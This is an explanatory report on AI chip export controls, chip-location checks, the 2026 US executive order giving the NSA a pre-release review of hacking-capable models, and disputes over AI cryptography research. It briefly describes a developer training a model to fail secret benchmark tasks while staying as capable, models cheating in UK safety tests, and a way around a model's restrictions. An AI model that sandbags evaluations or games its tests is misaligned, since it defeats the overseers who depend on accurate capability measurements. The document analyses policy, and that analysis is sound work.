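The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts licence applications from freedom-of-information requests unless the Commerce Department decides that releasing them is in the national interest. This is reasonable, because a published application would reveal a company's customers and prices to its rivals. But it also prevents outsiders from checking which Chinese buyers have received H200s or whether BIS is enforcing the 50 per cent cap. The relevant committees of Congress can demand the records, though they generally have to keep them confidential. Since August 2025 the department has also had to send Congress an annual report on applications to export to companies on its blacklists.

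A company on the Entity List can ask the officials to reconsider, but it has no right to see the classified reports behind the decision. It will probably get little help in court either, because the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review.

A dispute over a different blacklist showed why judicial review can matter. In January 2021 the Pentagon named the phone maker Xiaomi a Chinese military company. Xiaomi could challenge the designation under the ordinary review law, and its case revealed that the Pentagon had relied largely on the company's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. A judge blocked the designation in March, and the Pentagon soon dropped it. The evidence against Megaspeed may be far better, but Megaspeed would find it much harder to get a court to test it.

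Criminal defendants have stronger rights. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, prosecutors can ask a judge to let them replace a secret document with a summary. If the judge finds the summary unfair to the defendant, the government must either disclose the document or keep it secret and risk losing the charge. In 2011 prosecutors dropped ten felony charges against Thomas Drake, a former NSA official, after the judge made rulings that would have required them to reveal more about the agency's work than the agency wanted. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

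Prosecutors in smuggling cases can often avoid this choice. Investigators may learn from an intercepted call which warehouse to watch, but prosecutors may not need the call at trial once they have the false customs forms, bank transfers and chat messages. Proving who the chips were for is harder. The PLA is rarely named on an invoice, and the best evidence of a link to Chinese intelligence may be what an agency refuses to disclose.

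### Do the limits hold back the PLA?

McFaul and Bresnick use the PLA's purchasing documents to argue that the controls matter militarily. They found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In July 2025, the PLA sought a server with Nvidia H20s for simulations. In July 2024, it requested 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

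The PLA also benefits indirectly, by using commercial models trained on American chips. One unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, and another request concerned "psychological attack" and propaganda. Since companies build China's best models, McFaul and Bresnick conclude that limiting those companies' access to chips will eventually limit the military too.

The indirect route is the stronger part of this argument. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s needed less than a million dollars' worth, and border controls are unlikely to keep so few chips out of China when smugglers move them by the thousand. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips for months at a time. But the effect on the PLA would be slow, because it can keep using the models that Chinese companies have already released, and adapting them takes few chips. The controls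 would mostly make its future models worse than they would otherwise be.

Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips for security reasons. The requests show that parts of the PLA are willing to try, though the many documents that require domestic technology partly support his claim.

Critics of the controls also argue that they give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and encourage buyers to hide their purchases. DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run more of their models on domestic chips, and Beijing has issued guidance to limit the use of foreign ones. But domestic supply is small. Feith told Congress that America's leading AI chips were about five times as powerful as China's best, and cited an estimate that Huawei might produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States.

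Easier sales probably would not stop the switch to domestic chips. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that when the Trump administration offered the H200, its AI adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" it. The American restrictions probably strengthened Beijing's wish for independence, but Beijing did not give it up when Washington relaxed them. Not all Chinese buyers are following Beijing's line, however, and Northwestern Polytechnical bought two H200s in October 2026.

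The objection about concealment is more persuasive. BIS learns from a licence application who is buying, how many chips they want and what they will do with them. A buyer who expects a refusal has no reason to apply and may buy through a shell company instead. Case-by-case review should restore some of this information, although a company that works for the PLA will presumably lie or not apply.

The November rule may have the opposite effect. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to do more of their training at home. American investigators can sometimes inspect a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia, but they have little chance of getting into one in China.

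### Checking where a chip is

Reuters reported in August 2025 that investigators had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers. Several American lawmakers want the chips to transmit their location. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to be able to verify where their advanced chips are. In April 2026 it was among dozens of chip-control proposals that Congress had not yet passed.

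A check can work without satellite navigation. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time the reply takes sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, and so cannot make the chip seem closer than it is.

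The method depends on the key staying inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted it could leave a small computer in Singapore to reply in the chip's place. The method also works badly near the Chinese border, where a delay of a few milliseconds could place a chip on either side. A disconnected chip cannot reply, but if 500 chips stopped replying, inspectors would know which buyer to visit. The method does not address remote access, since a company in Hangzhou can use a chip in a Malaysian data centre while the chip stays where its licence requires.

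China treats such proposals as a security threat. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether H20 chips contained "back doors" that would give outsiders hidden access, and referred to American calls for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or remote off switches, and argued that building them in would help hackers. That December it was reportedly offering customers optional location software.

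Nobody has published evidence of a back door in the H20. The suspicion is still understandable, since Snowden's documents described NSA staff opening parcels of American network equipment bound for foreign customers and installing surveillance tools. H200s for China now also have to pass through the United States. A location check needs only a signed number from the chip, but a Chinese buyer would have to trust that the software producing it does nothing else. Independent experts could inspect that software, but they would have to do so again each time Nvidia updated it.

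## Orders and laws: what governments learn from AI firms at home

An American agency can learn about an American model by asking its developer. Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets out how agencies should do this for models unusually good at hacking. The order is public, but most of the scheme that officials built on it is secret.

The order followed a scare in April, when Anthropic held back Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The company gave about 150 organisations a preview so that they could repair their systems first. An early draft of the order would have given the government 90 days with such models, but the final version allows 30. Trump rejected the early draft hours before the planned signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump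 executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

### What the order sets up

The third section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA until 1 August to build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

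The same agencies had to design a voluntary scheme with the developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials and the developer choose those partners together.

The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting the White House, CISA and the Pentagon, but it is not entirely clear what the director decides. The order directs the agencies to determine the threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the director, which could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model passes it, or both. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* interprets it to mean that the director decides on each model.

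Officials may not use this section to require licensing or approval of new models. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer that disputed the label would have to sue under some other law. Only hacking ability counts towards the label, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at cyberattacks.

### One model, step by step

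Suppose an American company is training a model that it wants to give to selected partners on 31 March and to the public in late April. In January it asks whether the model is covered, and the NSA tests an early version. In February the director decides that the model is covered. The company gives government testers access on 1 March, the full 30 days before the partners get it.

| Step | What the developer can see | What its customers can see | What Congress can see |
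|---|---|---|---|
| January: the NSA tests an early version | That a test is under way, but not the questions | Nothing | Nothing, unless it asks |
| February: the director decides | The label, and the scores if officials choose to share them | Nothing | Nothing, unless it asks |
| March: the government has access | The terms it agreed to, and whatever the testers tell it | Nothing | Nothing, unless it asks |
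| 31 March: partners get the model | Who the partners are | The model, if they are partners | No list that officials must send |
| Late April: public release | Its own records of the process | The model, and anything the company may disclose about the review | The same as the public, plus any briefing it obtains |

The order neither bars officials from telling Congress more nor requires them to. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the company's engineers may never find out how their own model scored if they lack security clearances.

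The order also does not cover what happens on 31 March if the testers need more time or have found something alarming. On paper, the company can go ahead. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected to a different part of the scheme. "You can decline the program," he wrote. "You can't decline the label." He is right about models already on sale, because the NSA can test them through an ordinary account. To test a model before release, the agency would need the company's cooperation or a spy inside it.

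Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Another company had apparently warned officials of a way around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Anthropic disabled the models, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar called it the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company to shut off its models. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, and parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5.

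Any developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model will remember this. The government is also a large customer, and it can cause a company trouble in many ways unrelated to the order. Although the scheme is legally voluntary, refusing to take part is a considerable risk.

### CAISI goes quiet about American models

Until June, the main government body that tested frontier models was CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

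In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Budd, 2026). He mentioned its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

CAISI started publishing again within weeks, at least about Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), released on 17 July, found the model about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. CAISI has since published findings on a newer Z.ai model and, with British testers, on Moonshot's Kimi K3. But NIST lists no assessment of an American model after June.

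The pause may not have deprived the public of many reports on American models, because CAISI was already publishing few. The same list includes a joint British and American pre-release test of a model, but that dates from when CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute. The centre now has a third name, after Trump began calling AI "super intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it still leads "unclassified evaluations" of what commercial systems can do. It is unclear whether the centre may publish the results for American models.

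### A framework that is not classified but not public

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary scheme on time and would not disclose its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmark and the thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. Classifying the framework would have required an official to identify the damage from its release. The White House avoided this by not publishing it.

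The developers know more, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. They wanted to keep testing their models during development without government interference, and the White House reportedly agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. Only companies in the scheme would get the details, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

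Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask how officials would classify models as security risks and how a developer could appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days. On 9 September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). It was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

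The scheme exempts open models, a detail that became public when Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported it in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* after a White House meeting with the companies. The government could hardly expect Z.ai, a Chinese developer, to hand over its next model for review, but an American developer of open models could take part. Testing before release also matters more for an open model because nobody can recall it afterwards.

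The exemption also limits what the scheme can achieve. GLM-5.2 came out about four months after the American model whose hacking ability it matched. If that gap is typical, the review gives defenders a useful few months to fix their systems before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

### The NSA wants all the models

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference near Washington that "we want access to all the models". He did not name the companies the agency was talking to or say whether any had shared an unreleased model. As Defense One noted, "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the company's own service like any other customer, run a copy on government computers, or get a model early to test it.

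A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, had already directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the best models widely available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the memorandum as a companion to the order. The NSA therefore has conflicting roles, since it has to judge which models are dangerous and also wants to use them.

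The New York Times reported that the agency was trying out Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A 30-day test could also show the government how useful a new model would be as a weapon. If a model found an unknown flaw in a popular operating system during the test, the NSA could protect everyone by telling the manufacturer, or it could keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The government has a general procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but the order does not mention it.

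Probably no other agency could do the job as well as the NSA, which has the hackers. CISA lost about a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center. But a civilian body could still have reviewed the NSA's decisions, and the order only requires the director to consult others.

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates the federal effort on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. None of the three runs an intelligence agency, and Trump gave the group a wide brief that includes talking to consumers and religious organisations.

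### Did the government reject unreleased models?

In December, Axios co-founder VandeHei (2026) went much further in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writing that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

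The sourcing is thin. VandeHei wrote that he had picked up insights during a week of travel between Washington and San Francisco, but he attributed the claim to nobody, not even an unnamed official. He named no company or model and gave no date. He also thought that the NSA's hidden role had "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton, which appears to be his own inference. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so Trump may just have wanted an experienced regulator.

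It is also unclear what "rejected" means, because the order gives nobody the power to reject a model. Officials may have expressed concern and a company may have decided to wait. "Pulled back" would fit the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, though these were already on the market. It might also fit OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was available only to a limited group of organisations for two weeks before its wider release. If VandeHei was counting those cases, much of his claim was already public.

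Two days later the NSA said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it was responding to reports that it had asked companies to pause some cryptography research, and it did not say whether it had made that request (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). That leaves VandeHei's claim about rejected models unconfirmed. The claim is plausible, since the government had pressured developers before, but a single unattributed sentence is weak evidence. The public would not have to guess if the government published even the number of models it reviewed.

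### What has to be secret

The government has a good reason to hide the tests themselves. Anyone who had the tasks in a hacking benchmark could use them to train a model, much as DeepSeek did with mathematics problems. Attackers could also see which methods the government tests for and infer which it has not thought of. Hickok, who criticises almost everything else about the order, accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

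Developers could also misuse a published test. A company that wanted to avoid the label could train its model to fail the test's tasks but remain just as good at hacking.

These arguments are much weaker for the results. CAISI published GLM-5.2's hacking performance without publishing every task. An unreleased model's score is more sensitive, because foreign spies could use it to decide which laboratory to break into. That reason for secrecy mostly disappears once the model is released.

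Critics of the order mainly worry about who can check the NSA's work. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies on Congress's behalf. Records requests will not reveal the criteria or the results either. Hickok contrasts this with drug approval, where the government publishes its criteria and courts can later review the records. In The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the benchmarks are any good.

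Benchmarks often contain mistakes, and researchers usually find them when someone outside the team tries to reproduce a result. If the NSA's test underrated models that work in teams, for example, only people inside the scheme could notice. Congress and its auditors can still ask questions under their general powers, but they would first need to know what to ask about.

### Public thresholds, secret tests

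De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes that the government publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review but keep the test tasks secret. Export controls already use published thresholds, such as a performance score for chips and, in older encryption rules, the length of the key. For AI, a public threshold might be the ability to break into a defended company network without human help. A developer could then predict whether its next model would face review.

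The simplest threshold would be the computing power used in training, since a developer knows this in advance. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked, used 10^26 operations. De Mooy accepts computing power as a first filter but not as a measure of danger, because cheap additional training can make a finished model much better at hacking. Efficiency is a problem too. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would two years later take

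10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25

The model would be just as capable but fall far below the threshold. A fixed threshold would therefore need regular updates, along with tests of what the model can do.

De Mooy's other proposals deal with the gaps in the hypothetical case above. The review would have a time limit, after which the company could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Officials would have to explain their decision in writing, and the company could appeal to a different authority. Each year the government would publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Officials who failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress.

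Most of this would do little harm to security. Annual figures could expose individual companies, because only a handful build frontier models and each releases a few a year. If the government reported one restricted model, journalists would probably soon work out whose it was. That might embarrass the company, but a hacker would learn very little from it. The automatic release is harder to defend. Thirty days is not long to test a complicated model, and a dangerous one should not be released because the NSA is short of staff. De Mooy's exception for a specific legal power should cover that case, if officials realise in time that they need it.

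Publishing the rules would also help the companies. About 100 organisations have early access to restricted models, according to De Mooy, and nobody has published how officials chose them. A bank outside the group has to wait for tools that its competitors may already be using to repair their systems.

### China, Britain and the European Union

Chinese officials can demand much of what American officials request. The National Intelligence Law obliges companies to help the intelligence agencies, and anyone who obstructs them can be detained for up to 15 days. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, lets state security officers inspect a company's equipment and obtain its data during an investigation. Separate rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to explain their training data and algorithms to regulators on request.

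China's state-secrets law, revised in 2024, lists science and technology among the subjects that can be secret. Unlike the American order on classification, it does not require the government to own or control the information. A Chinese official might therefore find it much easier than an American one to declare a private laboratory's training method a state secret.

These laws set out what officials may demand, but no public count exists of how often they have demanded anything from an AI developer. Officials have less need to demand finished models because most Chinese laboratories publish theirs. The powers matter more for obtaining unreleased models, customer data and the true number of chips a company has.

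China can also stop people from leaving the country. People with access to state secrets need permission to go abroad, even for a period after they leave the job. The Counter-Espionage Law allows a temporary exit ban on any citizen whose departure could endanger national security. In March 2025 The Information, an American technology publication, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. It is not clear whether officials had ordered this. The reported withholding of passports and the official advice to AI researchers to avoid the United States suggest that the state and at least one company were treating engineers as people who hold secrets.

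No law in Britain obliges AI developers to hand over a model, so the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) depends on their goodwill, much as the NSA does. The institute tests leading models before and after release and works with the developers to improve their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It also regularly publishes findings. In July 2026, for instance, it described how frontier models cheat in its tests. This makes it hard to argue that developers will cooperate only if everything stays secret, though a company could still object to the release of a particular result.

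The European Union has the most detailed public rules. Its AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By published estimates, both Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max exceed that threshold, while only Grok 4 would exceed the old American one. A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission, which must publish a list of such models. The developer can argue that its model should not be on the list.

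Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge them in the EU's Court of Justice.

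The Act protects trade secrets, so the public will not see everything the Commission sees. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. A company that keeps its best model in the laboratory, or builds a system only for an army, may therefore be outside the Commission's reach.

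## Two disputes over secret cryptography research, 1970s and 2026

In 1978 the US government ordered two groups of inventors to keep their encryption devices secret. In December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research that could help break codes. In both cases, private researchers working without government secrets had produced work the NSA wanted to control.

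### Why banks and spies care about the same codes

When someone pays a bill online, their device scrambles the details so that anyone listening in gets gibberish. The only sign of this that most people see is the padlock in their browser, as Ben-Sasson (2026) notes in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*

Until the 1970s, the sender and receiver of an encrypted message had to share a secret key beforehand. An army could send keys by courier, but a bank could hardly do that for every customer. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid this, and the next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned the idea into a working system, RSA.

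A toy version shows how it works. A bank picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. A customer who wants to send the number 4 multiplies it by itself three times over and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

4³ = 64 = 33 + 31

The customer sends 31. The bank has used its two primes to work out a private number, 7. It divides 31⁷ by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can also work out the 7. Splitting 33 is easy, but real systems use products more than 600 digits long.

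Anyone may read how a public code works, which helps banks because outside experts can look for mistakes. The NSA has mixed interests because it has two missions, which its *Research Overview* lists as signals intelligence and cybersecurity. A strong public code protects an American bank, but it also protects a foreign ministry whose messages the agency wants to read.

### Letters and secrecy orders

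In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference with several papers on cryptography. He warned that publishing them might break the arms export rules, which covered code equipment. Meyer said he was writing as a private citizen, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the agency had not told him to write.

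The letter still worked for a while. While its lawyers studied the rules, MIT stopped mailing the RSA paper to the thousands of people who had asked for it. At the conference that October, Hellman gave his students' talks because Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. Nobody was prosecuted. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the export rules to stop such publications was unconstitutional.

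The government had more power over people who wanted patents. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order to keep his enciphering device secret. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle received one for the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler they hoped to sell for about $100. The government lifted Davida's order in June, after his university protested, and the Phasorphone order in October, after Nicolai's group went to the press. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, later called the Davida order a bureaucratic mistake and defended the Phasorphone order as a well-meant attempt to enforce a limit that others had already exceeded.

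### How a secrecy order works

Both orders rested on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Patent Office screens new applications and shows the sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. This applies even to inventions the government neither owns nor funded, whereas the ordinary rules let it classify only work it owns or has funded.

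An order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. An inventor who discloses the invention can lose the right to a patent and face a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison. The inventor can appeal to the Commerce Secretary or claim compensation, though it is hard to prove what a secret product would have earned. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to Patent Office figures that the Federation of American Scientists obtained. Most were renewals.

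The Act has little effect on people who don't seek a patent. Diffie and Hellman could publish their idea in a journal before any official had reviewed it, and an AI company today can keep a codebreaking method secret without filing an application.

### The voluntary review

Inman then tried persuasion. In January 1979 he gave a public speech, which was unusual for the head of such a secretive agency, and warned that "unrestrained public discussion of cryptologic matters" could seriously damage American intelligence. He wanted some legal limits but was willing to talk to the universities first.

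The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group whose members included Hellman and Davida. In 1981 the group recommended a trial in which researchers would send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and an advisory committee could review disagreements, but the author would make the final decision. Davida dissented because he thought the restraints would damage research and the NSA had not shown a need for them.

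Many researchers took part, and the NSA objected to only a few papers. The agency may have been reasonable, or people with troublesome results may not have submitted them. The arrangement also did not apply to foreign researchers, and cryptography was spreading to universities around the world.

In January 1987 the Patent Office, at the US Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on three researchers in Israel, including Shamir, who had already lectured on their invention abroad. The office lifted the order within weeks, reportedly with help from the NSA. Their invention was a method of proving identity using zero-knowledge proofs, an idea the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had helped create.

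Two years later, at the NSA's request, Xerox decided not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's. A programmer, John Gilmore, obtained a copy and posted it on the internet. By then few researchers treated the review as a serious constraint, and in the 1990s the argument moved to export controls on encryption software.

### The warnings of 2026

| Date | Event | Who stands behind it |
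|---|---|---|
| From the summer | AI companies privately warn the government about weaknesses in codes now in use | The companies confirm the warnings; the season comes from unattributed reporting |
| Some weeks before 3 December | The NSA asks OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and confine it to a small team | Unnamed people |
| 2 December | The NSA tells the public that AI companies have made discoveries affecting current codes | The NSA |
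| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that the discoveries are theirs | The companies |
| 8 December | The NSA says that it is not slowing AI | The NSA |

Anthropic had openly published earlier work in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026), which described AI-assisted attacks that did not affect any system in use. On the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed the timing because the world was just moving to new codes and AI could test them first.

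The findings that worried the government concerned codes already in use. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected. He wrote that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He attributed none of this to a named person.

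On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer codes designed to resist quantum computers. A deadline for those systems was already due on 1 January (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). The agency called the discoveries, together with existing worries about quantum computers, "a significant threat" (notice quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). But on the same day the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements (The Rupture Brief, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found*, 2026).

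That night eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to upgrade, as PBS News reported the next day in *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery and said there was no immediate threat.

The New York Times published its report on 3 December. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that, according to people familiar with the matter, the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. By the next day, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report.

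Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI settled some of this in a joint statement on 5 December. They said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, reported them promptly and consulted officials "on what to disclose and when". The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also said that the findings did not affect the federal post-quantum standards. Many people had confused the secret work with papers that Anthropic published on 30 November about some of the newer codes, but the companies said the two were unrelated.

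Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that the administration and the companies had coordinated their messages that day, after a week of conflicting warnings. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small. Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) separates the claims readers can check from those they must take on trust, and criticises the companies for disclosing almost nothing about what they had found.

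### Was there a pause?

Without mentioning a pause, the companies argued that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research and that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read this argument as pushback against restrictions on American companies. The argument may have been a reply to the NSA's request, or only to the newspaper story about it.

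VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause and added that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. His report makes it more likely that the administration made the request, though he and the Times may have spoken to some of the same people.

The NSA's reply on 8 December, which Barrett reported, does not rule out the request, because the agency could ask two companies to set aside one subject and still truthfully say it was not slowing AI. The agency did not say whether it had made such a request, so the most likely reading is that it asked for something like a pause. There is no good public evidence about how long any pause was meant to last or whether anyone stopped work.

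If the report is right, the NSA went further in 2026 than it had under Inman. His review covered publication, and researchers could keep working while the agency read their papers. A pause would stop the research itself. It would also have been harder to refuse than a letter from Inman, because six months earlier another part of the government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and the company had shut down two models.

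### How much time secrecy buys

Engineers can often fix a software bug with an update, but a mathematical weakness in a code means replacing the code wherever people use it. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to need several more years to replace theirs, but now say they will finish in the first half of 2027. Small hospitals and water companies will probably take longer. If the companies had published their methods in the summer, attackers could have started work before most of these organisations had made a plan.

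This is a strong argument for keeping the methods secret for now. It works best for future messages and for the digital signatures that prove who sent something. It works much less well for messages that an adversary has already recorded. The NSA itself warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to read later, and the new codes cannot protect a copy that is already in someone's archive. The weakness would have to stay secret for at least

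time needed to replace the code + time the information must stay private

Suppose a hospital needs two years to switch and its records must stay private for another twenty. The records would be safe only if nobody else found the weakness for 22 years.

Secrets of this kind have occasionally lasted that long, or nearly. In 1974 IBM's engineers found a powerful way of attacking codes, which the NSA already knew about. IBM agreed to keep it quiet, and it stayed out of the open literature until Shamir and a colleague, Eli Biham, published it around 1990. By 1973 mathematicians at GCHQ, the British eavesdropping agency, had secretly invented what was essentially RSA, but the MIT group came up with it independently four years later.

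The British case is probably the better guide to 2026, because AI lets many more people search. Suppose that five rival groups each have a 10 per cent chance of finding a given weakness in a year. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

With two groups it would be 19 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the real ones depend on how good foreign models are and how much computing power their owners can spare. American officials have some reason to think a shortage of chips would hold Chinese laboratories back. But OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses within months of each other, and the NSA, by issuing a public warning, told everyone else that there was something to look for.

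Theft could cut the time further. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. A small team with tight controls is easier to guard than a whole research department, which is the best reason for the arrangement the NSA reportedly wanted, and it doesn't require anyone to stop the research.

### Goldwasser's argument

Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, drew this distinction the day before the joint statement, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She welcomed closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and accepted that some discoveries need careful handling while people prepare a fix, but she objected to slowing the research itself. She argued that people come to trust codes that survive years of open attack, and that nobody can assume a mathematical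 discovery will stay inside one country or "a handful of AI laboratories".

She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography. OpenAI and Anthropic, which cited her article, have an interest in being left to do their research. These interests don't make the argument wrong. If the NSA persuades American companies to stop looking for weaknesses in codes and a foreign laboratory continues, the Americans may not learn of a weakness until someone has used it against them.

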